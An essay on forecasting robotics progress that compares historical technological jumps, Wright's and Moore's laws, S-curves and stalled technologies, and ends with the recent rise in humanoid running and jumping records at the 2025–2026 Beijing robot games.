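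Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting atomic nuclei, where much stronger forces are at work than in the bonds between atoms that chemical explosives rearrange. No improvement in chemistry could have made chemical explosives as powerful. A nuclear explosion also needs a chain reaction, which can't sustain itself below a critical mass, so using half the material doesn't produce an explosion half as large.

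Grace points out that other unusual circumstances contributed to the bomb's jump in explosive energy. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth developing on a huge scale, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. If physicists had known about fission for fifty years and worked on it with small budgets, they might have reached the same energy in several steps.

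*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) finds that the first device to use new physics is generally not useful, and treats the atomic bomb as the clearest exception. The first laser, for example, produced a spot of light too dim to photograph for publication. Theodore Maiman won the race to build it with a design that had less obvious practical value than his competitors' designs but was much easier to get working.

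Korzekwa thought the atomic bomb had a sudden effect and the laser did not because bombs were much more expensive to try. Lasers were cheap to build and improve, so the first one didn't need to be good. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained what he estimated was roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers had good reason to solve the practical problems before they used any of it. A reader of his essay objected that the energy in the nucleus was enough to explain the bomb's sudden effect, but Korzekwa replied that the laser's physical advantage over older lamps was at least as great.

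Robotics has no obvious counterpart to nuclear fission. People fold sheets and load dishwashers with muscles and skin, so the work doesn't require a force or energy source that engineers lack. Remote operators have already used existing robots to do some of this work. A new battery chemistry could suddenly increase how long a robot runs, and a new kind of artificial muscle could do the same for its strength per kilogram. But running for thirty hours instead of three wouldn't make a humanoid less likely to drop a glass.

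Robots are also more like lasers than bombs in how much each attempt costs. A company can build a clumsy prototype, watch it fail and build another. So if robots do improve through a breakthrough, the first version will probably work poorly.

### Money and ambition

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, and the ship needed no new science. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because Brunel thought it would be a good idea. He had already built railways, bridges and a series of steamships, including the first propeller-driven ship to cross the Atlantic.

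Demand for such a large ship on that route never came, so its owners put it on the Atlantic, where it couldn't compete with the ships already in service. A boiler explosion on the maiden voyage killed six people. Later the ship hit a rock that tore a hole nine feet wide and 83 feet long in its outer hull, and no dry dock in the United States was big enough to repair it. The owners sold the ship in 1864, and two years later it laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

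Korzekwa thinks that many of the records for ships and buildings were set when someone with the money and desire to build something enormous used methods and materials that were already available. He leaves these cases out of his essay on major advances because technique had little to do with them.

Jumps of this kind can far exceed other progress at the time. Egyptian builders raised the height of the world's tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, through five successive pyramids. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

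A jump in spending is also easier to see coming than a jump in technique, because budgets, factories and hiring are hard to hide. How far it puts a project ahead of the trend depends on how fast spending was already growing. In the discussion of Sempere's work in 2020, one commenter estimated that a secret Manhattan Project for AI would cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest AI projects at the time. But the computing power used in the biggest projects was growing so quickly that this increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump.

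The same arithmetic works for robots. Suppose that some measure of robot performance rises in proportion to spending, and that spending doubles every two years. A company would then need to spend 32 times as much as the previous leader to get ten years ahead. If spending had been growing by 5% a year, spending 63% more would be enough. Whether more money could make robot performance jump therefore depends on how fast spending was already growing, as well as on the size of the latest funding round.

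Spending could cause sudden jumps in robot features. A rich company could decide to build the strongest or fastest humanoid in the world, much as Brunel decided to build the largest ship. It could also hire thousands of people to record demonstrations for training. The effect on useful work would depend on how much each extra hour of demonstrations improves a policy, and performance seldom rises in direct proportion to spending.

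### The last missing part

In 1900 Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a glider that produced only about half the lift they had expected from the published work of earlier experimenters. Their 1901 glider did even worse. So they built a wind tunnel and instruments to measure lift and drag, tested 200 wing designs, and used the results to correct mistakes in the earlier calculations. Their third glider had longer, narrower wings, and its pilot could raise or lower the nose, turn it left or right, and keep the wings level. The brothers flew it hundreds of times in 1902, and the next year they flew a version with an engine.

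Others had already built gliders and light engines, but a stronger engine is of little use in an aircraft that the pilot can't keep level. Once the Wrights solved control and corrected the wing design, parts that had been nearly useless for flying became useful together. Sempere counts this as one of his big jumps and attributes it to the brothers being more analytical and capable than anyone before them.

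The Wrights made controlled, powered flight possible quite suddenly, but other engineers then spent years making it useful. According to Grace, the first planes travelled only hundreds of feet, and the Wright Flyer's top speed of about 30 miles per hour was roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Nobody flew nonstop across the Atlantic until 1919. AI Impacts found only one jump in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976, a moderate one in 1956 that equalled 19 years of progress at the previous rate.

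The parts of a technology can also exist for a long time in a place where they don't work well. Printers in China had movable type before Gutenberg, but Chinese writing could require more than 200,000 separate pieces, which often made movable type more expensive than carving whole pages into wooden blocks. The Latin alphabet required only a small set of letters. Sempere describes the result as a *hardware overhang*, meaning that equipment developed for a harder problem was already good enough for an easier one. Even then, AI Impacts found no robust jump in the number of books, although growth in Western European book production sped up from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

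Of the causes considered here, a missing part fits robots best. Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that today's robots lack only intelligence, which would mean there is a hardware overhang. Wang Xingxing complains that robot hands can't correct the last small error by touch, which points to a different missing part. New software can't give a sense of touch to a hand that has no suitable sensors.

How much one advance achieves depends on how many other things are still missing. Suppose a robot must grip well, understand the scene and avoid breakdowns to finish a job, and each of these goes right half the time, independently of the others. The robot then finishes the job one time in eight. If engineers perfect its grip, it finishes one time in four. If they then perfect its understanding, it finishes half the time, and if they also eliminate breakdowns, it always finishes. Each step doubles the success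 rate, but a customer will notice the last one most and may well give it all the credit.

Understanding AI used its interviews to list at least half a dozen abilities that robots lack. If the list is right, the next breakthrough in any one of them should bring a modest gain. A large jump would come only once robots were already doing well on the rest.

Grace also asks whether trends are smoother when they depend on more parts, but she doesn't yet have the data to tell. It seems likely, because a sudden advance in one part out of twenty should have only a small effect on the whole. However, AI Impacts' trends in basic physical quantities, which depend on few parts, weren't especially prone to jumps. The number of parts in a robot is therefore a reasonable argument for gradual progress, but there is little historical evidence for it.

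Teleoperation can show whether a robot's body or its policy is inadequate, because a person takes the place of the policy. If a robot drops glasses, and a skilled person controlling it through its own cameras and hands drops them too, a better policy alone probably won't fix the problem. The Wrights' glider similarly tested control without power. Anyone who watched it fly in 1902 could have seen that control worked, a year before the Wrights added an engine.

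### Before and after a breakthrough

Korzekwa noticed several patterns while working on the cases, but he didn't test them rigorously, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. His examples also come largely from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps.

The pattern Korzekwa illustrates best is that first versions are terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route across the ocean and crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save its first patient. Korzekwa's explanation is that engineers improve the few qualities a milestone requires and sacrifice the rest. A bomber that has to cross an ocean, for example, gains range but becomes worse at everything else it was good for.

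The first robot that can do ordinary housework in unfamiliar homes will probably follow this pattern. It may take all afternoon to tidy a kitchen, cost as much as a house and need a technician in the next room. A company might sensibly decide not to buy one, but it would be less sensible to assume that the robot would still be that bad five years later.

New technologies often improve much faster than the ones they replace. Korzekwa reports that the speed of crossing the Atlantic took about 300 years to double under sail and about 50 years under steam, and then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled every six months for over 15 years. He suggests that this happens because the first version of a technology can be improved in many easy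 ways, and because people learn faster once they have something to work on.

Progress can speed up without a jump. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards, yet AI Impacts found no point at which it was ten years ahead of its trend. Computer hardware improved very smoothly, without a similar speed-up, as engineers moved from one underlying technology to the next.

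Jumps and faster growth tend to go together. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in robot capabilities would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

Korzekwa also noticed that famous advances often follow less famous ones. Before penicillin, doctors already had a syphilis drug so much better than its predecessors that people called it the "magic bullet". Before the laser, the Manhattan Project had produced explosive flashes brighter than any earlier lamp. This earlier progress was often fast enough to shrink or eliminate the jump he and his colleagues had expected to measure. Rapid progress in robots now would therefore be compatible with a later breakthrough. Korzekwa admits that the pattern may be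 a by-product of a general speeding up of technology between 1700 and 2000.

In these cases, experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody succeeded. The engineers of the first transatlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, which eventually led to the cable's failure. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the bomb not to go off. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design would work.

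Roboticists disagree in much the same way today, but this isn't a sign that a breakthrough is close. Korzekwa studied only technologies that eventually worked. Experts presumably also disagreed about many that never did, and without those cases we can't tell whether disagreement is more common before a success than before a failure. But because experts also disagreed before some technologies succeeded, Jonathan Hurst's and Hans Peter Brondmo's doubts that a single breakthrough will arrive can't rule one out.

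## Technologies that improved steadily or stalled

Large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in the trends AI Impacts studied, so most of it came in smaller steps. The engineer Theodore Wright found a pattern in such steps in 1936, when he studied the cost of building aircraft. *Wright's law* is the regularity that the cost of one unit falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

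$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and $C$ is the cost of one unit at that point. $C_0$ and $x_0$ are the values of $C$ and $x$ at some starting date. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the unit cost by $2^{-\alpha}$, so an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.32 means that the cost falls by about 20% with each doubling.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated an experience-curve exponent of 0.38 for solar panels, meaning that the price falls 23% each time cumulative production doubles. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of one watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. At 23% per doubling, that fall of about 2,330-fold would take about 29 doublings.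 Early doublings are easier because they require fewer additional panels. Going from one thousand panels to two thousand lowers the price by the same percentage as going from one billion to two billion. Few humanoid robots have been built so far, so their cumulative production can double quickly, which is one reason to expect their prices to fall quickly at first.

*Moore's law* uses the calendar instead. Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now apply the name to any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

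$$C = C_0 e^{-\mu t}$$

where $t$ is the number of years since the start and $\mu$ is the yearly rate of decline. If this is right, costs fall with time whatever anybody produces. If Wright's law is right, an industry that stops producing stops getting cheaper.

The two laws give almost the same answer when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate $r$ per year, Wright's law implies a rate of decline $\mu = \alpha r$. For solar modules, $r$ was 0.318 and $\alpha$ was 0.38, which gives 0.121, the same rate that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. The table shows their estimates for six products as percentages.

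| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Years for cumulative production to double | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 1.2 | 39% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 38% | 1.1 | 36% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.2 | 11% |
| Polypropylene (a plastic) | 17% | 1.7 | 10% |
| Beer | 15% | 4.7 | 4% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 7.5 | 2% |

Each doubling of production made beer and polypropylene cheaper by about the same percentage, but polypropylene got cheaper more than twice as fast because its production grew much faster.

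The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law starts to matter when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their current rate, so growth must slow before then. Their forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour using Moore's law, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with slower growth in production.

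A government can make a product cheaper by buying a lot of it only if production lowers costs. The correlation between higher production and lower costs might partly arise because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The Second World War offers some evidence, because armies ordered equipment for reasons other than its falling price. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of that period which found that extra demand lowered costs, although a simple exponential trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law.

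### Forecasting the past

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It used *hindcasting*, which here meant fitting a formula to each technology's data up to some past year, forecasting the later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

Wright's law forecast best of the six formulas tested, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but it was dropped from the final comparison because it made large, erratic errors on later data, probably because its extra parameter had fitted noise. The differences between the formulas were also about ten times smaller than the differences between technologies, so whether a technology is erratic matters more to a forecaster than which formula they use.

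Forecast errors grew with the length of the forecast. Using data from 1977 to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error thus grew from a factor of two in either direction to a factor of about five.

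Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors should grow in this way. They assumed that each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random surprise, and that the next year starts from wherever the cost has ended up. The expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of cost, is then proportional to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from surprises piling up. The second comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, which takes the forecast further off course every year. With five past changes, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty.

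They tested this on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the formula predicts, because good years and bad years each tend to come in runs. Costs that fell faster also varied more from year to year. If robots start to improve quickly, forecasts of their progress will probably become less precise.

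All of these tests used the cost of a product, so they can't show how soon a robot will manage a task it currently fails. They also need a unit that stays the same over time. Farmer and Lafond couldn't correct for how much television sets had improved, and a humanoid sold in 2026 isn't the same product as one sold in 2023. A thousand boxes moved would be a better unit, if robot companies published the cost.

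### When one part changes the others

Wright's law describes a pattern without explaining it. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation based on how the parts of a technology depend on one another.

In the model, a technology is a set of parts or production steps, each with its own cost. One step might be moving a box across a room, which a factory could do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version. That part and every part that depends on it then get new, random costs. The inventor keeps the change if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise goes back to the old design and tries again.

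Suppose that every change affects $d$ parts, including the one the inventor picked. After many attempts, the average cost of the whole technology follows

$$C \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $t$ is the number of attempts and $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. This has the same form as Wright's law if attempts rise in proportion to production.

This is because several lucky draws have to happen together. If each part's new cost is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a part that changes alone and currently costs 0.1 has a one in ten chance of getting cheaper at each attempt. If two parts have to change together and cost 0.1 between them, the chance is one in 200, and for three parts with the same combined cost it is one in 6,000. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, halving the cost requires the total number of attempts to double when $d$ is 1,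 grow eightfold when $d$ is 3, and grow about a thousandfold when $d$ is 10. When $d$ is 3, the cost falls by about 20% with each doubling, a common figure in real industries.

In the model, the total number of parts does not affect the long-run pace, although more parts make the slow start longer. Grace asks whether trends are smoother when they depend on more parts. Under the model, smoothness depends on how many parts are tied for slowest to improve.

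McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts. In one design, four parts tied as the slowest to improve, and the total cost fell steadily. In another, a single part improved more slowly than the others and gradually came to make up most of the remaining cost. The total then hardly changed until one of the rare improvements to that part cut it sharply. So a technology can stall for a long time and then improve suddenly, even though its inventors have been doing the same kind of trial and error throughout.

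Unlike this inventor, real engineers learn from earlier attempts and can rearrange the design. McNerney and colleagues suggested comparing the layouts of real products with their cost histories, but they didn't do it, and $\gamma$ would be hard to measure.

A robot's hand seems to have a high $d$. One response to Wang Xingxing's complaint about robot hands would be to add better touch sensors. But sensors add weight and wiring at the end of the arm, so the shoulder and elbow motors work harder and the battery runs down sooner. A policy trained on the old hand also won't have learned to use the new signals, so somebody has to collect new training examples. Changing only the policy is much easier, because engineers can test a new version in simulation and install it without changing the hardware.

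If this is right, software should improve faster than hands, and hands should limit robots for long stretches between occasional large improvements. This is only an informed guess. A better answer would need a table showing which parts of a robot affect which others, like McNerney and colleagues' table for the 13 parts of a car's brake system. Companies could weaken the links between parts, for example with a standard wrist connection or a policy that works with several kinds of hand.

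### S-curves

Wright's and Moore's laws have no ceiling, but an individual technology usually does. Its progress often follows an *S-curve*, which rises slowly while engineers work out the basics, quickly once they know what to improve, and slowly again as they run out of improvements. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is performance, $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the date when performance reaches half the ceiling.

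Early data are of very little use for estimating the ceiling $L$. If two technologies both start at a performance of 1 and at first double about every two years, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000, they reach 7.5 and 7.9 after six years, and 91 and 506 after twenty. Yearly changes in solar module prices typically differed from their average by about 15%, and noise of that size would hide the six-year gap.

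Some technologies have physical limits that can be calculated in advance. Coal-fired power stations turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, and Farmer and Lafond point out that even doubling this to two thirds would only halve the coal they need. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, is about what it was in 1890, and fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of the electricity. This leaves little room for coal power to become much cheaper. A robot's success rate on a given task can't exceed 100%, but nobody can calculate from first principles whether a particular training method will stop at 80% or 99%.

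A series of S-curves can also look like one smooth line. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as the sum of several S-curves, each from a different innovation. The total shows no break because when one technology begins to level off, the next is already improving quickly.

That smooth progress takes effort. Chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research, and the cost of building a chip factory doubled about every four years. Even so, the number of components on a chip went from doubling every year to doubling every 18 months and later every two years, according to *Moore’s law revisited through Intel chip density*.

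Anyone who extends a smooth trend is therefore assuming that the next S-curve will begin before the current one flattens. Robot policies have already gone through several methods, from hand-written rules to vision-language-action models. If the newest method levels off early, progress could stall for years, even if a better one eventually follows.

### Long quiet periods and short busy ones

In a 1986 paper on cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson described long periods of small improvements in technology interrupted by rare breakthroughs. Some breakthroughs built on existing companies' skills, while others made those skills obsolete.

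Anderson and Tushman developed this into a cycle in a later paper, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*. In this cycle, a breakthrough opens an *era of ferment*, in which rival versions compete. This era ends when most of the industry settles on one version, the *dominant design*. Small improvements then continue until the next breakthrough.

Anderson and Tushman tested the cycle on cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. The breakthrough itself never became the dominant design, and the version that did was behind the best performance available at the time. Sales always peaked after the dominant design emerged. Anderson and Tushman report that most of the technical progress came during the eras of ferment, and less than half came from the small improvements in between.

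This evidence partly supports people who expect a breakthrough in robotics, since it implies that progress is concentrated in certain periods. However, an era of ferment is a period when many designs compete, so it needn't include any single advance equal to ten years of earlier progress. The sample is also small, with only three industries, all of which lasted for decades.

Robotics looks more like an industry in ferment than one with a dominant design, because companies still build policies in several different ways. If it follows the same pattern, the robot that eventually sells in large numbers will look rather different from the machine that first amazes people, and it won't be the most capable robot of its day.

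### Missing technologies

Every curve described so far comes from a product that lasted long enough for someone to record its cost. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but required at least ten consecutive years of figures for both cost and production, so a product that failed in its third year couldn't qualify.

Hindcasting solves part of the problem, because each forecast uses only data from before its date, but it doesn't help with the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, corn and sugar. They based this decision on each technology's full record, which a forecaster with six years of data wouldn't have had. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn that it probably has a "strong sample bias".

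About 80% of these technologies clearly improved. The share among all new technologies is probably lower by an unknown amount. Some of the 13 may have been improving too slowly for a short record to show it.

Selection doesn't make every forecast too optimistic, though. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert opinion, Moore's law and Wright's law on six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost falls than actually happened. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts for more than about a decade ahead tended to predict slightly faster falls than happened.

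The objection is strongest for products that barely exist yet. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) notes that for a young technology, the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production is either very uncertain or impossible to determine. Forecasters can reasonably extend the long cost and production records of factory robot arms, but no such record exists for a general-purpose robot that works reliably. Applying Wright's law to such a robot assumes that someone will first build one good enough to sell.

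### Why technologies stall

Nuclear power and solar power started at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells were first used in practice in 1958, on the Vanguard I satellite. While solar modules became more than two thousand times cheaper, the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants generally rose two- to threefold, according to Farmer and Lafond. For several decades, forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. In Britain, the planned Hinkley Point plant had an agreed price of about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour and was scheduled to open in 2023, but it missed that date.

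The cost of building nuclear plants rose over the decades in the United States and several other countries, even as builders gained experience. *The structure of technological learning* calls this negative learning, and in Wright's formula it would mean a negative $\alpha$. The physics of fission hadn't changed, so the plants hadn't reached a natural limit. One cause Farmer and Lafond mention is the cost of making electricity safer and cleaner, so part of the increase paid for safer plants. The cost figures alone can't show how much of the rest came from regulation and how much from construction problems.

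Supersonic passenger flight stalled for other reasons. Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, at about twice the speed of sound, and made its last commercial flight in October 2003. Only 14 of the planes entered airline service, with British Airways and Air France. They burned a lot of fuel to carry about a hundred people, so tickets were very expensive. Their shock waves also reached the ground as a loud boom, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many routes that might have been profitable. Passengers lost the option of supersonic flight even though engineers could still build planes that fast and air forces kept flying them.

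Onshore wind power shows how part of a technology can stall while the rest improves. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbines got about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation, stayed roughly flat for almost three decades. Bigger turbines made wind power cheaper but were probably harder to put up. Solar panels stayed about the same size, and both the panels and their installation got about 12% cheaper each year. If these trends continue, wind electricity will never fall below about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. Companies that buy robots could face a similar cost floor if the machines get cheaper but hiring engineers to set them up in each building does not.

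How long a stall lasts depends on its cause. A physical limit holds until somebody finds a different principle to build on, but a government can lift a ban in a day, and demand may return when fuel prices or wages change. These causes would also look different in robotics. If sales of humanoids fell while the best machines kept getting better at handling unfamiliar objects, the cause would be prices, customers or rules. If the best machines stopped improving even though companies kept spending more on them, the current methods would probably be near their limit.

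## Walking and running: slow decades, then a fast one

Two-legged robots were slow and unsteady for about forty years. In 1973 a group at Waseda University in Tokyo finished WABOT-1, which many historians count as the first full-scale humanoid robot. Honda's first walking machine, from 1986, took nearly five seconds per step. Robots like these kept their weight above the foot on the ground, so they could pause in mid-stride without toppling but couldn't move quickly. In the 1980s Marc Raibert, who later founded Boston Dynamics, built one-legged machines that hopped without stopping. They stayed upright only because a controller kept adjusting where the foot would land next, which is closer to how people run.

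Honda unveiled ASIMO, a child-sized humanoid robot, in 2000. It could run at 6 kilometres an hour by 2005 and 9 by 2011, about the pace of a gentle jog. Its computer planned each step to keep the robot balanced, which worked as long as the floor was as the plan assumed. In 2006 ASIMO fell on a staircase in front of an audience in Tokyo.

### The contest of 2015

In June 2015, 23 teams brought their robots to Pomona, California, for the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had set up the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when no robot could go into the damaged plant and do a person's work there. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross or clear some rubble, climb a few stairs and complete a surprise task. Each of the eight tasks was worth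 one point. Operators directed the robots from a distance over a data link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable.

Three teams scored all eight points. KAIST, a South Korean university, won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC, a research institute in Florida, took about 50 minutes with Atlas, a humanoid from Boston Dynamics, and Carnegie Mellon University took about 55. The winning robot avoided much of the walking because it could kneel and roll on wheels. Many of the others fell, and videos of the falls became more famous than the results. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a journalist who covered the field at the time remembers humanoids constantly falling, while a four-legged robot trotted up stairs and recovered from kicks.

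### Motors that give way

An electric motor spins fast but turns weakly, so robot makers put a gearbox between the motor and the joint. In many older humanoids the motor turned about a hundred times for each turn of the joint. This made the joint strong, but also very hard to push from outside, because any push had to spin the motor's rotor a hundred times as fast. If the rotor has inertia $J$ and the gear ratio is $N$, the inertia that an outside push meets at the joint is

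$$J_{\text{joint}} = N^2 J$$

At a gear ratio of 100, the motor adds ten thousand times its rotor's own inertia to the joint. When the foot hits the ground harder than planned, the leg can't fold quickly enough and the gear teeth take the shock.

Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, got around this in his four-legged Cheetah robots. He used wide, flat motors strong enough to need a gear ratio of only about six, which multiplies the rotor's inertia by about 36. Wide rotors have more inertia to begin with, so the gain is smaller than the two multipliers suggest, but the leg now gives way when something hits it.

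Such a motor also works as a force sensor. With so little gearing, the force at the joint is nearly proportional to the electric current, so a computer can calculate one from the other and make the leg behave like a stiff or soft spring. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on Atlas at Boston Dynamics for many years, told Quanta Magazine that this lets engineers leave out dedicated force sensors, which saves money and reduces complexity. According to the magazine, the change from heavy hydraulic machinery to these motors came in 2016, and the motors have since become cheaper and easier to get.

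### From equations to practice

Engineers used to write a robot's walking controller themselves, and to make the calculations manageable they pretended that the robot was much simpler than it was. A common choice was the *linear inverted pendulum*, which treats the whole body as a single weight on a massless leg, always at the same height:

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{h}\,(x - p)$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal position of the weight, $p$ is the point where the foot presses on the ground, $h$ is the height of the weight and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the body gets ahead of the foot, it accelerates further ahead. For a weight 90 centimetres up, a small lean grows tenfold in about 0.9 seconds, so the controller has to put the next foot in the right place before then. The equation leaves out the swinging arms, the weight of the legs and any moment when both feet are off the ground, so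 engineers had to write extra rules for all of these.

Engineers who use reinforcement learning in simulation no longer need the pendulum model, because the policy learns to balance and coordinate the whole body at once. Kuindersma says the model has "gone by the wayside".

No simulator exactly matches the real robot and its surroundings. The real floor may be more slippery, a motor may respond a few milliseconds late, and the battery may weigh more than the design specified. A policy can learn to depend on details that are true only in the simulation, and the robot may then fall over at once on a real floor.

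The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. The training program gives every virtual robot slightly different properties, such as a heavier torso, a weaker knee or a slower sensor, and shoves it at random moments. A policy that stays upright on thousands of these variations will probably stay upright on the real robot too, as long as the real robot's properties fall within the range. Engineers also measure how their motors respond and copy that into the simulator, and they let the policy use only signals that the real robot's sensors can supply. They often test the policy first with the robot hanging from a frame. Training on so much variety makes the gait cautious, since a policy that must handle ice and a weak knee can't rely on a perfect push-off.

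Neither advance was enough alone. Kim says people had tried reinforcement learning on robots before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever the policy makes a mistake or the robot hits an obstacle. He credits reinforcement learning with solving much of two-legged locomotion and calls the hardware "the enabler". The new motors probably also improved the simulations, because a joint whose force follows its motor's current is easier to model than one with a stiff, high-friction gearbox.

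With better motors alone, engineers would still have had to write every movement by hand, which was slow but workable. In 2017 Boston Dynamics made a hydraulic Atlas do a backflip with a controller based on the physics of the robot's body, without reinforcement learning or cheap yielding motors. A rich laboratory of experts could therefore already produce acrobatics, and those two advances made them possible for many more companies.

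In 2022, Cassie, a robot made up of two sprung legs and no torso, ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds. It started and finished standing, without falling. A team at Oregon State University had trained it in simulation, and the run was an early sign of what such training could do.

### Records in Beijing

Beijing held the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025 and the second a year later. It has also held two half-marathons with a race for humanoids, in April 2025 and April 2026. The table gives the best official results, most of them from Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026).

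| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 2.3 times | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 2.8 times | 3:26.00 |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 3.2 times | 57:20 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 3.5 times | – |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | 3.9 times | – |

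In the 2025 100-metre race, the organisers multiplied the times of robots that steered themselves by 0.8 (Yu 2025, *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*). A self-steering Tiangong Ultra from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics won with a time of 21.50 seconds, ahead of a remote-controlled Unitree H1 at 22.08. Yu credits the win to the rule, which makes sense only if 21.50 is the adjusted time. In that case the Tiangong took about 27 seconds, and the fastest robot of 2025 was an H1 that ran the semi-final in nearly 20.

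The robots also became more autonomous, which race times don't measure. At the 2025 games, Wang Xingxing said that the H1 could run without a remote control but that Unitree had used one for the sake of speed, according to Huanqiu (2025). In 2026 every robot in a running event had to be fully autonomous, and officials checked this before each race, according to Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026). Tiangong Ultra had followed the painted lane lines in 2025, but by 2026 it was working out its position on a map of the track and no longer needed to see the lines.

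Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the opening day in 2026, 8.86 in the semi-final three days later and 8.64 in the final, but it couldn't stop after the finish line. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes several finalists crashing into a padded barrier beyond the line, staff spraying them with fire extinguishers, and almost all of them leaving on stretchers. A robot moving at the winner's average speed hits a barrier as fast as if it had fallen nearly seven metres.

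The sprinters also lacked parts that a working robot needs. Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that the builders had removed the hands and many of the joints in the arms, hips and ankles. He called the machines "barely humanoid" and said they could only accelerate in a straight line. That can't be true of every version of Tiangong Ultra, because the same model won the 400 and 1,500 metres, which have bends. But his description fits the 100-metre machines, and it makes their record look like the Paris Gun's, an extreme result in one quality achieved by sacrificing others.

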